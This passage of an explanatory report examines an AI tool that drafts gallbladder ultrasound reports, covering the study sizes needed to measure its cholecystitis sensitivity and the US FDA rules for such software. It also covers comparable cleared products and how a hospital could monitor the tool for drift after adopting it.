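| 683 | about 8,000 | 3 points |

The roughly 78 cases at Johns Hopkins are enough to show that the classifier misses most cholecystitis at its chosen threshold. With that many cases, a measured sensitivity of 15.6% means the true figure is between about 9% and 25%. But if the developers lowered the threshold and measured a sensitivity of 80%, they could barely distinguish it from the 71% that Huang and colleagues found for human operators.

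The 8.5% comes from radiologists' reports, so the share of patients with confirmed disease may differ. That share was 16% in the emergency department that Srivastava and colleagues studied, and at that rate the requirement would fall to about 1,530 scans.

One hospital system collecting at the Johns Hopkins pace would need more than two years to reach 2,900, while four could finish in about seven months. Using four would also test whether accuracy still drops outside Johns Hopkins, as it did in the preprint, although each system would supply only about 60 cases, giving a margin of error of about 10 points.

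### Reading with and without the tool

A silent test measures the tool alone, but patients would depend on a radiologist working with it. Researchers could study the two together by having radiologists read every scan twice, several weeks apart, once with the draft and once without. They could also randomly assign each new patient to a radiologist who has the draft or one who does not.

Suppose the draft would raise radiologists' sensitivity from 71% to 80%, by helping them in 12% of cholecystitis cases and misleading them in 3%. If radiologists read every scan both with and without the draft, researchers would need about 143 cholecystitis cases, from about 1,700 scans, to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level. If each scan were instead randomly assigned to be read with or without the draft, they would need about 710 cases, from about 8,400 scans.

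Double reading is much cheaper, but only one of the two reports can guide a patient's treatment. A randomized trial could also measure what happens to patients:

- cases of cholecystitis that the signed report missed and doctors found within 30 days
- time from the scan to surgery, drainage or antibiotics for patients with confirmed cholecystitis
- referrals to a surgeon for patients who turned out not to need one.

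A lower threshold would reduce missed cases but increase unnecessary referrals. Missed cases are uncommon. Radiologists would miss about 25 per 1,000 scans at a sensitivity of 71%, and 17 at 80%. The hospital should leave the surgery predictions out of the first trial, since most of the "yes" answers in the preprint were wrong.

### How US rules treat each function

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software for diagnosis and treatment. Congress exempted some software that advises doctors. According to the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), nonbinding guidance that the agency issued on 29 January, the exemption covers only software that meets all of these conditions:

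- It does not analyze medical images or signals.
- It works with medical information, such as patient records and clinical guidelines.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgment.
- It lets the professional check the basis for each recommendation.

The tool's classifier fails the first condition because the FDA counts ultrasound scans as medical images. The agency would regulate the classifier according to what it shows the radiologist. Under the FDA's *Product Classification*, triage software may move an urgent scan up the list and send an alert, but it may not pass on anything else from its analysis. The classifier names 18 medical conditions, so the developers would have to reduce its output to an alert or seek clearance for it as detection and diagnosis software.

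Triage software is in class II, the middle of three risk levels, and reaches the market through a process called 510(k). The manufacturer has to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. According to FindLaw's *Radiological computer aided triage and notification software*, the evidence includes accuracy with confidence intervals and whether doctors review urgent scans sooner. The manufacturer must also break down the results by disease stage and imaging equipment.

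The rule for detection and diagnosis software requires a similar breakdown that also covers patients' medical history and users' experience, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. Guo and colleagues do not report results by scanner type.

Whether the FDA enforces its device requirements for report-writing software depends mainly on where the findings come from. The agency does not intend to enforce them when the software summarizes a radiologist's findings and suggests a diagnosis for the radiologist to review, provided the software meets the other conditions. Software that analyzes the images to produce the findings remains a regulated device.

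The tool falls under regulation because it writes the Findings from 32 frames. It leaves the Impression to the radiologist. A program that wrote only the Impression, using the radiologist's own Findings, might avoid regulation. For *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, Carey asked Bill Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute about a version of the FDA guidance from earlier in January. Lotter also expected little change for software that analyzes images directly.

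The surgery predictor is harder to classify. It works mainly from text, and the FDA treats a radiology report as medical information, not as an image. But the tool's drafts come from image analysis, and the predictor may use image data directly. The predictor also outputs only "Yes" or "No," so a surgeon has no reasoning to check.

Urgency is another obstacle to an FDA exemption, because the university promotes the prediction for patients who need surgery right away. The FDA does not exempt software for time-critical decisions, because a doctor is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice. In one FDA example, software that recommends a course of care for chronic back pain can avoid enforcement, but the same software cannot if it is used for acute back pain after an injury.

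A different design might qualify for the exemption, such as one that matches a radiologist's signed report to published guidelines and lists surgery, drainage and other options for a stable patient, with the reasons for each.

### What a Breakthrough designation means

Several companies have announced that their report-drafting software received a Breakthrough Device Designation, which does not allow them to sell it. According to the FDA's *Breakthrough Devices Program*, the designation is for devices that could improve the treatment or diagnosis of life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating conditions. The manufacturer gets more feedback from the agency, including on study design, and priority review of its application. The device still has to meet the FDA's standards for safety and effectiveness.

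By 30 June 2026, the FDA had granted 1,320 designations, and 210 of those devices (16%) had reached the market. Some of the others were designated recently and may still reach it. The FDA generally cannot disclose a designation before it authorizes the device unless the company has made it public, so the tool's developers could have applied for one without the public knowing.

A manufacturer can get authorization without running a clinical trial. Many Breakthrough devices go through the 510(k) process, which typically does not require one, according to Stanford Law School's *The Growing Use of the FDA Breakthrough Devices Program and Recalls* (2026). Recalls have affected about one in ten of the authorized devices.

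### Similar products

Cognita Chest X-Ray, which drafts X-ray reports, was reportedly the first generative AI tool in radiology to receive the FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation (Hall, 2026, *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA’s Breakthrough Device Designation*). Aidoc's First Read, which also drafts chest X-ray reports, had received the same designation by June (Imaging Technology News, 2026, *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*).

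Harrison.ai announced in November that the FDA had designated its drafting software a Breakthrough Device (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026). The company says that the software is for investigational use only and that the FDA has not cleared it. In the company's tests, the drafts contained an average of 63% of the abnormalities that a radiologist working alone had missed. That figure measures only the possible benefit, since a draft can also introduce errors.

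The FDA has already cleared one product that drafts reports from ultrasound images, though only for the breast. DeepHealth announced the clearance on 30 July, according to Axente (2026) in *DeepHealth Receives FDA Clearance for AI-Powered Breast Ultrasound*. The software locates suspicious lesions, describes their shape and edges, and generates a report with findings and impressions. The radiologist makes the final assessment.

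DeepHealth tested the software with 16 radiologists. Healthcare Dive reports that it improved their sensitivity for breast cancer by 8% and cut their reading time by 37%, though the company had not yet published the full results. A similar study of cholecystitis detection would be a more useful test of the CU Anschutz tool than asking radiologists to guess which report AI wrote.

DeepHealth also sells a more general reporting tool, Reporting Pro, which launched in June and combines dictation with AI findings, measurements and AI-generated impressions, according to Imaging Technology News' *DeepHealth Launches Reporting Pro to Automate Radiology Report Writing* (2026).

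In November 2025, the FDA cleared a2z-Unified-Triage to flag seven urgent conditions on CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis, including acute cholecystitis, or gallbladder inflammation (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Grants Clearance to a2z Radiology AI for Unified-Triage*, 2025). In September 2026, the agency cleared a related product, a2z-Abdo-Triage, for ten more findings, including appendicitis and abscesses (Hall, *FDA Clears AI-Powered Triage Software for 10 Findings on Abdominopelvic CT*, 2026). Both products move suspected emergencies up the radiologist's list, but they do not draft reports and cannot help a patient who has only an ultrasound.

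AI is also common in ultrasound machines, but much of it does simpler jobs. The handheld scanner company Clarius offers 30 AI models in its app, of which 12 automate steps in measuring the heart, bladder and other structures, and 14 add illustrations and labels to the live image, according to Imaging Technology News' *Clarius App Includes 30 Specialized Ultrasound AI Models* (2026).

In the European Union, software that informs diagnosis or treatment generally needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organization that checks medical devices. The resulting CE mark lets the manufacturer sell across the EU. *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (Blake, 2026) describes a September 2026 certificate that allows Vara's software to report normal breast screening exams in 32 European countries without direct review by a radiologist.

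The ultrasound tool, as the preprint describes it, would be dangerous for this kind of autonomous reporting because its classifier misses so many cases of cholecystitis.

### After a hospital adopts the tool

Even if the tool is cleared, the hospital should test it on its own recent scans before radiologists see any drafts, and adjust the thresholds if the manufacturer allows it. It should also check the image preparation, because the cropping program might cut off part of an organ or leave text in the frame if a scanner has a different screen layout.

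The same problems can appear later, when the hospital buys new scanners or updates scanner software. They can be detected earliest in the results for common conditions. Based on the preprint's figures, the classifier would flag gallstones in about 47 of every 100 scans. In a hospital that does 100 scans a month, that number would rarely vary by more than 10 by chance, so a sudden fall to 35 should be investigated. The classifier would flag cholecystitis only about three times a month, so if a new scanner cut that rate in half, the change could take half a year to become clear.

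The hospital also needs to look at outcomes, because the number of flags can stay steady even if the flags are wrong. Each month, it could count the patients who had surgery for cholecystitis but whose drafts had not mentioned it. This would take little work, though it would miss cholecystitis in patients who never had surgery.

A new report template can cause a different kind of drift. The tool would keep writing in the old format, so radiologists would have to edit each draft more even if the findings were as accurate as before. Radiologists may also make fewer edits because they have stopped checking closely, even if the drafts haven't improved.

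In *Evidence-Linked Radiology Reporting*, a design proposal from the company Xylemed, Kazemzadeh and Naderi (2026) recommend recording the versions of the model and template, every edit, and any incidents. Version records matter more as manufacturers gain ways to update cleared software, because a hospital that tested one version could later be using another. In 2026, the FDA's *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging* order created a class II category for measurement software with a "predetermined change control plan," which sets out in advance the updates a manufacturer may make.

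In October 2025, a manufacturer asked the FDA to exempt certain kinds of radiology AI from premarket 510(k) review, according to the ACR. According to AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*, the manufacturer argued that the US process is burdensome and leads companies to offer narrower products in the US than in Europe.

In April 2026, the FDA rejected the arguments for an exemption, including a broad claim that users can detect performance problems, according to AuntMinnie. A radiologist who corrects one draft at a time would have trouble noticing if the share of gallstones the tool misses rose from 22% to 40%. The ACR suggests that accreditation of imaging departments could add checks after a hospital installs the software.

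In Kazemzadeh and Naderi's design, the clinician who interprets the scan remains responsible for the signed report. That is reasonable for errors the clinician can see, such as a draft that places a cyst in the wrong kidney. But the hospital chooses the tool and its thresholds, and the manufacturer knows how the last update changed it, so both should answer for problems that no single scan would reveal. Keeping the original draft with the signed report would help show whether an error came from the tool or from editing. This division of responsibility doesn't settle how a court would divide liability.
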